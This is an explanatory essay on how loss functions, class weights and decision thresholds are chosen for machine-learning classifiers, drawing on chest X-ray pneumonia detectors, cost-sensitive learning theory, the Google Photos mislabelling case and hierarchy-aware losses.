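# How training objectives are chosen for machine-learning models and how deployment context enters development

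## What is decided when a model is trained?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or chest X-rays into pneumonia or no pneumonia. In machine learning, the sorting rules come from examples rather than being written by hand. Developers collect examples with recorded answers and choose a loss function, a formula that scores how bad each prediction is given the recorded answer. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the average loss over the examples as small as it can. That average is the training objective, and the adjusted program is the model.

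Most developers choose their loss function from a short list of standard ones, none of which contains information about what happens to a person when the model is wrong. Some errors can do far more harm than others. A missed pneumonia may delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to unnecessary antibiotics, as Rafferty and Rajan (2025) point out in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. A team that trained with a standard loss may still have accounted for this difference, because the loss is one of a sequence of choices and the team can consider harm when making others.

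CheXNeXt, a well-documented pneumonia detector, illustrates the sequence. It is a neural network, a model built from many layers of simple arithmetic, that takes a frontal chest X-ray and outputs a probability for each of 14 findings, including pneumonia. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues described it in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (2018). Rajpurkar, Irvin and much the same group of Stanford colleagues had presented an earlier detector in *CheXNet* (2017).

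### What to predict, and from which data

The developers first need a target variable, the recorded quantity the model learns to predict. Ideally this would be whether the patient has pneumonia, but the Stanford group had ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. It extends a database introduced in *ChestX-ray8* (2017), which used software to extract disease labels from radiologists' written reports. The target was therefore whether the software had found pneumonia in a report, which is two steps removed from whether the patient had it.

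Both steps can go wrong. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report from another public collection that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the labelling software had marked the image as pneumonia. For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner had a radiologist check the labels of about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and a second collection. The paper recommended that every team releasing such data do the same.

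The CheXNeXt developers knew that some of their labels were wrong, so they trained a first batch of networks, used these to relabel the images, and trained the final networks on the new labels. An image counted as positive if it was positive in either the original labels or the first networks' predictions. This rule can add pneumonia labels but never remove them, so a false label like the one above would remain. The rule leans towards over-diagnosis, but the developers introduced it to repair labels and did not argue for it on the basis of harm.

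The choice of data also determines which patients the model learns from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet and tested it across hospitals. Pneumonia labels appeared on 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, though different software had labelled the two sets, which may account for part of the gap. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pneumonia image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without pneumonia; guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai images by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time, so the model may have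 scored well partly by recognising the hospital.

### The loss

The simplest loss for a classifier is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues (2023) explain in *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* that it can't be used directly for training. The usual training algorithms look for small changes to the parameters that would lower the loss, but a small change usually doesn't alter how any case is classified, so the 0-1 loss stays the same.

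Developers mostly use cross-entropy, also called log loss, because it changes smoothly and is lowest on average when the model outputs the true probabilities. For one case, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded class. If the label is pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the model gave it 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. The loss is also about 3.0 if the patient does not have pneumonia and the model gave it a probability of 0.95. Missed cases and false alarms therefore produce the same loss when the model is equally confident in them, regardless of how much each would harm the patient.

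A developer can change this by multiplying the loss on each class by a weight. CheXNet's weights depended on how common pneumonia was in the training images, not on a judgement about harm. The weight on pneumonia cases was the share of training images without pneumonia, and the weight on other cases was the share with it. At the frequency Zech and colleagues counted in the whole NIH collection, 1,353 images out of 112,120, one pneumonia image would weigh about 82 times as much as one image without pneumonia. At Mount Sinai's frequency, the same formula would give a ratio of about 2, though a missed pneumonia is no less dangerous there. CheXNeXt's weights also depended on how common each finding was.

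### Which trained model to keep

Training produces many candidate models, and developers have to choose among them. The CheXNeXt team saved each network after every pass through the data and kept the version with the lowest loss on a separate set of images. The team then selected ten networks by their average error on held-out images, and the final system averages their predictions.

The team compared the system with radiologists using evaluation metrics, which developers compute after training and which may differ from the loss. On pneumonia, CheXNeXt had an AUC of 0.851 against 0.823 for nine radiologists, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rafferty and Rajan object that because AUC measures ranking across all possible cut-offs, it hides the unequal harms of missed cases and false alarms at the cut-off a clinic would use. The team also reported F1, which combines the share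 of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found. F1 gives one missed case the same weight as one false alarm. A team that had estimated the harm of each error could instead have chosen the model with the lowest total harm.

### From a probability to a decision

A probability is not yet a decision. Somebody has to set a decision threshold, the probability above which the system acts as if the answer were yes. The reasoning starts from a cost matrix, a table giving the cost of each possible decision for each true class. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, use the illustrative assumption that a missed pneumonia is 99 times as costly as a false alarm:

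| | Patient has pneumonia | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act (treat or investigate) | 0 | 1 |
| Do not act | 99 | 0 |

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the rule of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost, which is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability of pneumonia. Acting costs 1 if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Not acting costs 99 if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is 99p. Acting has the lower expected cost when 1 − p is less than 99p, which means p is greater than 0.01.

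Suppose a patient has a 0.05 probability of pneumonia, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 99. The expected loss is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 from acting and 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 from not acting, so the right decision is to act, even though "healthy" is much the more likely label. Over a hundred such patients, acting on all of them produces about 95 false alarms, for a total loss of about 95, while acting on none misses about five cases, for a total loss of about 495.

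In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two error costs, so only the ratio of those costs matters. If correct decisions also have costs, each error cost is the cost of the error minus the cost of the correct decision for the same patient. When the error costs are equal, the threshold is 0.5, which means choosing the more likely label. Elkan notes that standard learning methods for two classes implicitly use this threshold.

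The rule depends on calibration. Among patients to whom the model gives a probability of 0.05, for example, about 5 in 100 should actually have pneumonia. If the true figure were 5 in 1,000, the average loss would be 0.995 for acting and 0.495 for not acting, so the right decision would change from acting to not acting.

A calibrated model can become miscalibrated when it is used at a new site. Suppose a model is calibrated at the NIH and gives an image a 0.05 probability of pneumonia. If lungs with pneumonia look the same at Mount Sinai as at the NIH, healthy lungs do too, and only the frequency of pneumonia differs, then Elkan's formula for a changed base rate gives a probability of about 0.69 for the same image at Mount Sinai.

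Class weights also disturb calibration. Under Autor and colleagues' formula for weighted cross-entropy, a perfectly trained model with a weight ratio of 82 outputs 0.5 for a patient whose true probability of pneumonia is about 1.2%. Using a threshold of 0.5 on that model would therefore come close to applying the 99-to-1 rule, without anyone having estimated the harm of a missed case.

Teams set thresholds in several ways. For CheXNeXt, Rajpurkar and colleagues chose the threshold for each finding that gave the highest F1. Zech and colleagues trained with plain cross-entropy but then, to imitate a screening programme, set the threshold so that the model caught 95% of pneumonia cases. This roughly prioritises avoiding missed cases, but anyone who looked only at the loss would not see that priority.

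Calculations from figures in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) show how much the threshold matters. The researchers applied one unchanged model to patients of a Munich university hospital. For comparison, an expert radiologist read a sample of 200 outpatient images and saw signs suggesting pneumonia in 47. At the vendor's default threshold, the model missed 22 of the 47 and raised 20 false alarms. At a lower threshold that the researchers derived for outpatients, it missed one and raised 108 false alarms.

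The lower threshold is much less accurate, getting 45.5% of all cases right against 79.0%. But if a missed case is weighted 99 times as heavily as a false alarm, the lower threshold does far better, with a total weighted error of 207 against 2,198. The two thresholds do equally well when a missed case counts a little over four times as much as a false alarm. Rudolph and colleagues used a different rule to set the threshold. They lowered it until each further percentage point of cases found would add more than one percentage point to the share of all patients flagged. For outpatients, this raised the share of X-rayed patients flagged from 18.2% to 69.9%. Whether that is acceptable to a clinic depends on what it does with an alert.

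### Who acts on the output

An alert might move an image to the top of a radiologist's pile, or it might lead directly to a prescription. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of reading in the first case and leads to an unnecessary course of antibiotics in the second, so the right threshold differs even if the model and the patient are the same. A model's deployment context consists of the people, decisions, workflow, data and institutions involved in its use. CheXNeXt's deployment context had not yet been settled. Its developers mentioned prioritizing the reading queue, supporting clinical decisions and large-scale screening as possible uses, and wanted tests in clinical settings first.

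A person who acts on the output can also correct it. Neither CheXNeXt nor the radiologists in the comparison could see the patient's history, but a doctor on a ward would usually know about a fever and a cough. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* (Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists read the X-rays of 375 patients with the help of one model at two preset thresholds. The model alone correctly cleared 39.0% of patients without lung opacities at the lower threshold and 54.7% at the higher one. When radiologists made the final decision, they correctly cleared 52.3% and 57.3%.

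Tomiyama and colleagues conclude that the threshold can influence how well radiologists perform, but their baseline suggests the influence was small. The radiologists cleared 54.8% and 59.1% when they read without the model in the same two sets of sessions, so most of the five-point gap was there before they saw any output. A threshold that looks too risky for a model working alone may do much less damage when a specialist reads every image, though a clinic without a radiologist would not have that protection.

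The choice of loss is therefore weak evidence of whether a team considered harm. A team that used a standard loss may have dealt with harm in the labels, the choice of model, the threshold or the instructions to the people who use the system, and a weighted loss may have weights unrelated to harm, as CheXNet's does. Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and accounting for the harm of each kind of error only at the decision, and Autor and colleagues found in experiments on chest X-rays that this worked better than weighting the loss. But teams that could handle harm at a later step may not do so. The documented choices for CheXNeXt include weights based on frequencies and thresholds based on F1, and neither rests on an estimate of the harm done by a missed pneumonia. It remains an open question which of these steps development teams actually use to account for the harm their systems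 can do, and why they choose those steps over the others.

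## Why is cross-entropy the usual loss for classification?

Most current learning algorithms for classification minimise cross-entropy, according to *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023). Its mathematical advantages are well understood, but much less is known about why engineers choose it.

### Training needs a slope

Even a team that cared only about the number of errors couldn't train on the 0-1 loss, which counts them, because it gives the usual algorithms no slope to follow. For many kinds of model, no practical algorithm can minimise it, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) point out in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. Developers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smoother formula that stands in for the one they care about.

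For a two-class model, cross-entropy has a simple slope, the predicted probability minus the label. The model computes a score z, which can be any number, and uses the logistic formula to convert it into a probability s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let the label y be 1 for a patient with pneumonia and 0 for a patient without. If y = 1, the loss is −log s, and its slope with respect to z is s − 1. If y = 0, the loss is −log(1 − s), and its slope is s. Both slopes equal s − y.

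With more than two classes, the softmax function replaces the logistic formula. It raises e to the power of each class's score and divides by the total of these values. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is again the probability minus the label. Suppose a model for skin lesions gives a probability of 0.7 to a harmless mole, 0.2 to melanoma and 0.1 to another cancer, and the recorded answer is melanoma. The slopes are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, so the next training step pushes the melanoma score up and the other two down, with a much stronger push on the mole score than on the other cancer's.

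Squared error, the square of the gap between label and probability, is also smooth, but it works less well with the logistic formula. If a patient has pneumonia and the model outputs 0.05, the slope with respect to the formula's input is −0.95 for cross-entropy and about −0.09 for squared error. At an output of 0.001, the slopes are −0.999 and about −0.002. A model trained on squared error therefore learns very little from its worst mistakes.

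*Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that cross-entropy and the logistic formula are a matched pair, which makes the loss convex in the score. Its graph is bowl-shaped, with no higher local minimum where training could get stuck. In a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, the whole training objective is then convex too. This was a strong argument for cross-entropy in 2006, when Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks. Neural networks have since come back, and their training objective is not convex in the parameters even with cross-entropy. The main advantage cross-entropy still has for them is its well-behaved slope.

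### Does a low loss mean few errors?

A surrogate loss such as cross-entropy is useful only if minimising it also reduces the error rate. Even a model that knew the true probabilities would make some errors. If patients with certain symptoms have a 5% chance of pneumonia, the most accurate answer is "healthy", which is wrong for 5% of them. A model's excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds this unavoidable minimum, and its excess loss is the amount by which its surrogate loss exceeds the lowest achievable value.

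Bartlett and colleagues worked out which surrogate losses are consistent, meaning that the excess error goes to zero whenever the excess loss does. The margin m is the score if the true class is positive and minus the score if the true class is negative. A convex loss in m is consistent exactly when its slope at m = 0 is well defined and negative. Cross-entropy as a function of m is log(1 + e^(−m)), whose slope at zero is −1/2, so it is consistent.

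For cross-entropy, their formula also implies that the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.005 therefore guarantees an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best possible. Guaranteeing one percentage point requires an excess loss of 0.00005, which is a hundred times smaller. Zhang had published a bound of this kind in 2004, under stronger conditions.

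The theorem compares a model with the best of all possible functions and ignores errors caused by limited data. Real models can represent only some functions, and *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* gave the first bounds for cross-entropy that take this into account. However, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) shows that the losses commonly used against adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause an error, have no useful guarantee of this type.

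Consistency makes cross-entropy acceptable, but many other losses are also consistent, including the hinge loss used by a family of classifiers called support vector machines. The hinge loss's ideal score depends only on which class is more likely, so it is −1 whether a patient's probability of pneumonia is 0.05 or 0.45. That is enough to achieve a low error rate, which counts all errors equally. But a clinic that considers a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm needs to know whether the probability is above 0.01, and it can't determine that from a score of −1.

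### Why the output is a usable probability

Cross-entropy does give the clinic what it needs, because it is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probability. The proof takes two lines. If the true probability is p and the model reports s, then

expected loss = −p log s − (1 − p) log(1 − s)

slope with respect to s = (s − p) / (s(1 − s))

The slope is negative when s is below p and positive when s is above p, so the minimum is at s = p.

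Some natural-looking losses, such as absolute error (the distance between label and prediction), lack this property. The expected absolute error is p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s. For p = 0.05 this is 0.05 + 0.9s, which is lowest at s = 0. A model that minimized this expected error would output zero for a patient with a 5% chance of being ill, and the clinic would wrongly send that patient home.

A model that reports true probabilities works for every cost ratio. A clinic makes the wrong decision only if its threshold lies between the model's probability and the true one. If the clinic's two error costs are scaled to add up to 1, the expected cost of that mistake is the distance from the true probability to the threshold, which can't be more than the distance from the true probability to the model's. So if the model's probabilities are nearly right, every clinic's decisions will be nearly as good as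 they can be, whatever its costs.

Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, so propriety alone isn't a reason to prefer cross-entropy. Painsky and Wornell (2018) prove in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* that, with two classes, the excess cross-entropy is an upper bound, up to a constant, on the excess of every other smooth, proper and convex loss. Developers who don't know which of these losses their users will care about therefore have a reason to choose cross-entropy, since minimising it gives some guarantee for all of them.

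Squared error offers no such guarantee for cross-entropy. If the true probability is 1 in 100 and the model reports 1 in 10,000, the excess squared error is only about 0.0001, while the excess cross-entropy is about 0.036. The difference can matter to someone for whom a missed case is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, who should act at 1 in 100 but would not act at 1 in 10,000. Painsky and Wornell also point out that, in exchange for its generality, cross-entropy can converge more slowly than the alternatives as predictions approach the truth.

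With more than two classes, cross-entropy is the only proper loss that depends solely on the probability given to the recorded class. This makes it convenient to compute, but the loss is unaffected by how the model distributes the remaining probability. In the skin example, the model gave melanoma a probability of 0.2, so the loss is 1.61 whether the other 0.8 went to another cancer, which might lead to a biopsy anyway, or to a harmless mole.

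### An average over everybody's costs

Cross-entropy equals a weighted total of decision costs, even though it contains no cost matrix. Buja and colleagues trace this result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues use it to argue that researchers should judge classifiers by the consequences of decisions.

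A false alarm has penalty c and a missed case has penalty 1 − c. The penalties add up to 1, so the threshold is c. For the 99-to-1 clinic, c = 0.01. Regret is the penalty for a decision minus the penalty for the right decision for that patient, so it is zero unless the decision is wrong.

Now take a patient who has pneumonia and for whom the model predicts s. Users whose c is below s act, and have no regret. Users whose c is above s don't act, and have a regret of 1 − c. Add up the regret over all possible users, giving each value of c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)):

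∫ₛ¹ (1 − c) / (c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ₛ¹ (1/c) dc = −log s

This is the cross-entropy for that patient. If the patient does not have pneumonia, the users with c below s raise a false alarm, at a cost of c each:

∫₀ˢ c / (c(1 − c)) dc = ∫₀ˢ 1/(1 − c) dc = −log(1 − s)

Squared error comes from the same calculation with an equal weight on every c. For the patient with pneumonia, the integral of (1 − c) from s to 1 is (1 − s)²/2, which is half the squared error. Flores and colleagues state the result without the half, but their proof ends with a factor of 2, and Painsky and Wornell list a weight of 2 for squared error, which agrees with the integral. The constant doesn't change which model scores best and matters only for reading a squared-error score as a cost.

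Cross-entropy gives equal weight to every tenfold range in the ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a false alarm. Users who consider a missed case 10 to 100 times as bad as a false alarm get the same total weight as those who consider it 1 to 10 times as bad, or 100 to 1,000 times.

Such a broad average is reasonable when nobody knows how bad each kind of error would be, or when this differs between users. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone has COVID-19. One user may want to know whether the person can go for a walk, and another whether the person can work in a nursing home. Future treatments may also bring risks and benefits that developers could not have listed when they trained the model.

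### The cost ratios nobody has

Usually, though, something is known about the costs, and then part of the average is irrelevant. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, the model predicts 0.05, and everyone at the clinic agrees that a missed case is at least 9 times as costly as a false alarm. The integrals above show which users' regret makes up the loss for this patient:

| How costly a missed case is, compared with a false alarm | Share of cross-entropy | Share of squared error |
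|---|---|---|
| More than 19 times | 0% | 0% |
| 9 to 19 times | 23% | 10% |
| 1 to 9 times | 54% | 62% |
| Less costly than a false alarm | 23% | 28% |

Only the first two rows describe people at the clinic, so 77% of the cross-entropy comes from trade-offs that nobody there would make. Almost a quarter comes from hypothetical users who would rather miss a pneumonia than raise a false alarm. Raising the prediction from 0.05 to 0.1 would correct every wrong decision at the clinic and lower the loss by 0.69. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 would lower the loss by another 2.20 without changing any decision. Squared error is even less suited to this clinic.

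This wasted effort can harm real users only if the model is too limited to get all the probabilities right, because improving them for imaginary users can then make them worse for real ones. Buja and colleagues recreated a simulated example by Hand and Vinciotti in which the ideal boundary between acting and not acting is a straight line for every cost ratio, but its direction changes with the ratio. A linear model trained on cross-entropy has the same direction for all its boundaries, and here that direction suited equal costs. When they put most of the weight near c = 0.3, the model's boundary was close to the right one for that value.

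The researchers saw a smaller effect in a real dataset of 724 diabetes records. They weighted the loss towards users for whom a false alarm is 9 times as harmful as a missed case, and compared it with cross-entropy over hundreds of random splits. Compared with cross-entropy, the weighted loss led to significantly less harm from errors at a ratio of 19 to 1, a borderline improvement at 9 to 1, and slightly worse results when both errors were equally harmful.

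Gopalan and colleagues give a similar example, in which the best linear boundary turns as the costs change. Recalibrating the linear model after training doesn't help users with other costs, because its boundary points in the wrong direction. So training once and letting each user set a threshold can fail if the model is too simple. Their remedy is a predictor calibrated within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall. They prove that users can adapt it to a wide range of convex losses and do almost as well as the best model in a chosen comparison class.

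Buja and colleagues expected flexible models to gain less from a weighted loss, since these models can fit one range of probabilities well with less loss of accuracy in others. A case study by Flores and colleagues suggests that the gain can still be noticeable. They predicted breast cancer risk with XGBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees. Doctors use such predictions to decide whether to recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen, and proposed thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers modified one model's training to use an internal threshold of 2%. Its cross-entropy was worse than the ordinary model's, 0.193 against 0.155, but its average regret over the range of proposed thresholds was about a fifth lower. This is weak evidence of how often a team could expect such a gain, because it comes from one dataset on which none of the models predicted cancer well.

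A team that knows its range of costs can't simply cut the rest out of the training loss. Flores and colleagues define a version of cross-entropy that covers only a chosen range, but they intend it for evaluation. It is flat outside the range, so if an ill patient's prediction fell below the range, training would have no slope to follow, as with the 0-1 loss. Buja and colleagues avoid the flat regions by using smooth weights that peak at the relevant costs, but the resulting loss is not convex. Among the losses in their family that are convex with the logistic formula, cross-entropy puts the least emphasis on extreme cost ratios. Some of the emphasis that seems wasted on irrelevant costs is therefore needed to keep the loss easy to minimise.

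### Convenience and custom

Engineers may also choose cross-entropy for practical reasons. Programming libraries make it easy to use. PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn each offer more than a dozen losses, as Gopalan and colleagues note, and in Keras, another library, a developer can select one by typing its name. Using a clinic's own costs, by contrast, requires someone to find out what they are. In some cases the loss is already fixed, since logistic regression, a standard statistical method, minimises cross-entropy by definition, and scikit-learn's ready-made neural-network classifier offers no other loss. However, scikit-learn's SGDClassifier, which trains linear models, uses the hinge loss by default.

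Changing the loss can also mean choosing new hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as how far the parameters move at each step. For common networks, developers can often copy settings that worked for others with cross-entropy. A different loss has different slopes, so those settings may not work as well. Researchers also have reason to keep cross-entropy because, if they change both the network and the loss, they can't tell which change made their accuracy differ from a published result.

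These explanations are plausible, but there is little evidence of how much each one matters. Flores and colleagues write that practitioners use losses such as cross-entropy "largely based on their differentiability", meaning that the losses have a slope that training can use, but they offer no survey or interviews to support this.

For *What Do Developers Ask About ML Libraries?* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), three doctoral students sorted 3,243 highly rated questions about ten machine-learning libraries from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. In the median library, 2.16% of the questions were about choosing or creating a loss function, while about 23% were about building the model. Loss-function questions were more common in libraries for neural networks, at 3.74% for TensorFlow, 4.09% for Keras and 6.10% for Caffe.

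Islam and colleagues conclude that choosing a loss is difficult in these libraries, but their figures only weakly support this. The 6.10% for Caffe is about eight of only 132 questions. The category also mixes developers who don't know which loss to use with developers who are trying to write their own. A low count could mean that developers were content with the standard answer or that they never thought to question it. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since Caffe and Theano, two of its ten libraries, have largely fallen out of use. Finding out why engineers choose a loss would require asking them or reading the records of their design decisions.

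## Do models trained to treat all errors alike make worse errors?

In 2015, soon after Google released its Photos app, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell treats the case as an example of a badly chosen loss function.

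Russell writes that it is "unclear" exactly how the error occurred, but "almost certain" that Google's algorithm minimised a loss that "assigned equal cost to any error". Under such a loss, calling a person a gorilla would have counted the same as confusing a Norfolk terrier with a Norwich terrier. Russell infers this from common practice and offers no evidence from inside Google.

He also distinguishes perceiving from deciding. If a network only passes probabilities to other software, he sees no problem in training it to be as accurate and well calibrated as possible. The problem starts when the system posts a label, because posting has consequences. This suggests that the fault may lie more in the decision rule than in the training. Cross-entropy rewards true probabilities, which are useful however bad each kind of error is, but a service that always posts the most probable label treats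 all errors as equally bad.

Suppose that calling a person a gorilla is 1,000 times as bad as calling a gorilla a person, and that a photo must show one or the other. A photo-labeling service should then post "gorilla" only if the probability that the photo shows a gorilla is above 99.9%. A service that posts the most probable label would post it at any probability above 50%.

Two former Google employees gave a different explanation in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), saying that the training images included too few photos of Black people and that Google had not asked enough employees to test the feature before its release. Both explanations could be true. A model that has seen too few Black people might give "gorilla" a probability of 99.95% for a photo of a person, and even the stricter threshold would not block that label.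 Better data would make such errors rarer, but a service with so many users would still make some, and users would see more of them if it treated all errors alike. According to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), a Google executive promised work on both problems in 2015, including "words to be careful about in photos of people" and better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

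The block on the label lasted for years. In 2018 a Google spokesperson confirmed that the app also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey", according to a Wired article in the AI Incident Database. In May 2023 New York Times reporters tested Google Photos on a collection of 44 images, and it found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. Apple's app also failed to find most primates. This appears to be the latest published test. Google has since added a Gemini-based search to Photos. Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026) describes a planned switch for returning to the classic search, but does not report whether either version finds gorillas.

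Blocking a label has the same effect as setting a threshold that no photo can reach. Google's spokesperson said the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm", a judgement the company applied after training.

### A million kinds of error

A model that chooses between two classes can make two kinds of error, and knowing how many times worse one is than the other is enough to set the threshold. With n classes there are n(n − 1) kinds, because the model can mistake each class for any of the n − 1 others. Four classes give 12 kinds of error, and 1,000 classes give 999,000. Russell thinks that Google would have found it very difficult to specify in advance how bad each kind would be.

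Class weights don't solve this problem, because they set only one number per true class. A heavier weight on photos of people would raise the penalty for mislabelling a person as "lamppost" as much as for "gorilla". Some researchers therefore derive the penalty for each error from a hierarchy, a tree that groups classes into increasingly broad categories.

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, applied this approach to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos used to compare image classifiers. Its classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning. They measured the severity of a mistake as the height in the tree of the lowest category that contains both the predicted class and the true one. Mistaking a car for a lamppost is more severe than mistaking it for a bus, because cars and buses are both vehicles, while only a broader category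 contains both cars and lampposts. One extra level can be a large difference, because the number of classes in a category grows roughly exponentially with its height.

Bertinetto and colleagues compared well-known ImageNet networks developed over several years. Top-1 error, the share of images for which the class the network ranks first is wrong, had fallen dramatically, but the average severity of the remaining mistakes had barely changed. Severe mistakes had become rarer, but only about as fast as mild ones. The researchers suspected that this was partly because few modern training methods used information about how classes are related. The trend alone can't confirm this, since it doesn't compare those networks with similar ones trained to avoid severe mistakes.

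The organisers of the annual ImageNet competition once also used a hierarchical score to measure how severe errors were. They found that it ranked the entries in the same order as top-1 error and top-5 error, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five most probable. From 2012 they used only top-5 error, the simplest of the three. Bertinetto and colleagues argue that the field then lost interest in hierarchical measures, especially after a celebrated neural network from that year was published with only top-1 and top-5 results.

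The hierarchical score averages severity over all images and counts a correct answer as zero, so it equals the error rate multiplied by the average severity of a mistake. If every entry's mistakes are about equally severe, the score ranks entries by their error rates. The agreement between the rankings was therefore a sign that the entries differed little in severity, and it gave no reason to think that severity was unimportant. But once the organisers dropped the score, entrants had less reason to try to reduce it.

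### Two losses that use the hierarchy

Bertinetto and colleagues proposed two modified versions of cross-entropy. A class hierarchy might group cars and buses as vehicles, and lampposts and trees as roadside objects. Given a photo of a car, two models both assign "car" a probability of 0.2. The first assigns 0.7 to "bus" and 0.1 to "lamppost", while the second assigns 0.1 to "bus" and 0.7 to "lamppost". Standard cross-entropy is 1.61 for both, although the first model is much closer to the truth.

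Their hierarchical cross-entropy splits the loss into one term for each step down the tree. The first term is the negative log probability of "vehicle", and the second is the negative log probability of "car" given that the object is a vehicle. The terms are 0.11 and 1.50 for the first model, and 1.20 and 0.41 for the second. The method gives less weight to lower steps. If the second step counts half as much as the first, the losses become 0.86 and 1.41, so the model that confused a car with a lamppost now has the higher loss. The parameter α controls how fast the weights shrink, and at α = 0 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

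The other method, soft labels, keeps the cross-entropy formula but changes the recorded answer. It takes some of the true class's probability, which would otherwise be 1, and spreads it over the other classes, with more for those nearby in the tree. Each class gets a share proportional to e^(−βd), where d is the severity of confusing it with the true class, divided by the height of the tree. In the example with β = 5, "car" gets 91.3%, "bus" 7.5% and the other two classes 0.6% each. A lower β spreads the probability more widely.

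The researchers trained the same type of network with each loss on two collections. One was a subset of ImageNet with 608 classes, and the other was iNaturalist, which has photos of 1,010 species arranged in a biological taxonomy. These were the results with strong settings:

| Collection and loss | Images wrong | Average severity of a mistake | Average severity over all images |
|---|---|---|---|
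| ImageNet subset: cross-entropy | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| ImageNet subset: hierarchical (α = 0.5) | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet subset: soft labels (β = 5) | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| iNaturalist: cross-entropy | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist: hierarchical (α = 0.5) | 52.1% | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| iNaturalist: soft labels (β = 10) | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

Both losses made the average mistake milder but led to many more mistakes. Weaker settings looked better on iNaturalist, where hierarchical cross-entropy with α = 0.1 matched the error rate of ordinary cross-entropy and lowered the average severity of a mistake from 2.43 to 2.33. On the ImageNet subset, a weak setting lowered severity only from 6.97 to 6.87, and the error rate rose slightly.

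Bertinetto and colleagues also shuffled the hierarchy at random and trained networks to follow it. These networks' mistakes, measured on the shuffled hierarchy, were much more severe than those of networks trained with the real one. Training seems to work best when the classes grouped together in a hierarchy also look alike, so it may work less well when the penalties for errors don't match how similar the classes look.

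That is a problem for cases like Google's, where the harm comes from racist history and not from a large difference between the classes. Humans and gorillas belong to the same biological family, so under a biological taxonomy this measure would count Google's mistake as mild. In another example, AlgorithmWatch revealed in 2020 that image-labelling software had labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun" (*Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*). A thermometer and a gun are both hand-held devices, so a tree of object types could place them fairly close together. *Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) points out that a different hierarchy implies a different impact for the same error. Its scoring method lets testers set the penalties themselves.

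### Milder mistakes or just more of them?

Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) argued in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* that the apparent improvement came largely from extra mild errors. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes, each with a severity of 7, and a second model makes the same ten plus ten more, each with a severity of 1. The second model's average severity is 4 instead of 7, although it does no better on any image.

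The researchers retrained the networks and counted mistakes at each level of severity. With strong settings, both modified losses led to about as many severe mistakes as cross-entropy and many more mild ones. The table above fits this result. On the ImageNet subset, the network trained with hierarchical cross-entropy made about 57 more mistakes per 1,000 images than the one trained with cross-entropy. If the original mistakes had stayed the same, the additional mistakes would need an average severity of about 4.4 to produce the reported figures, well below the original average of 6.97.

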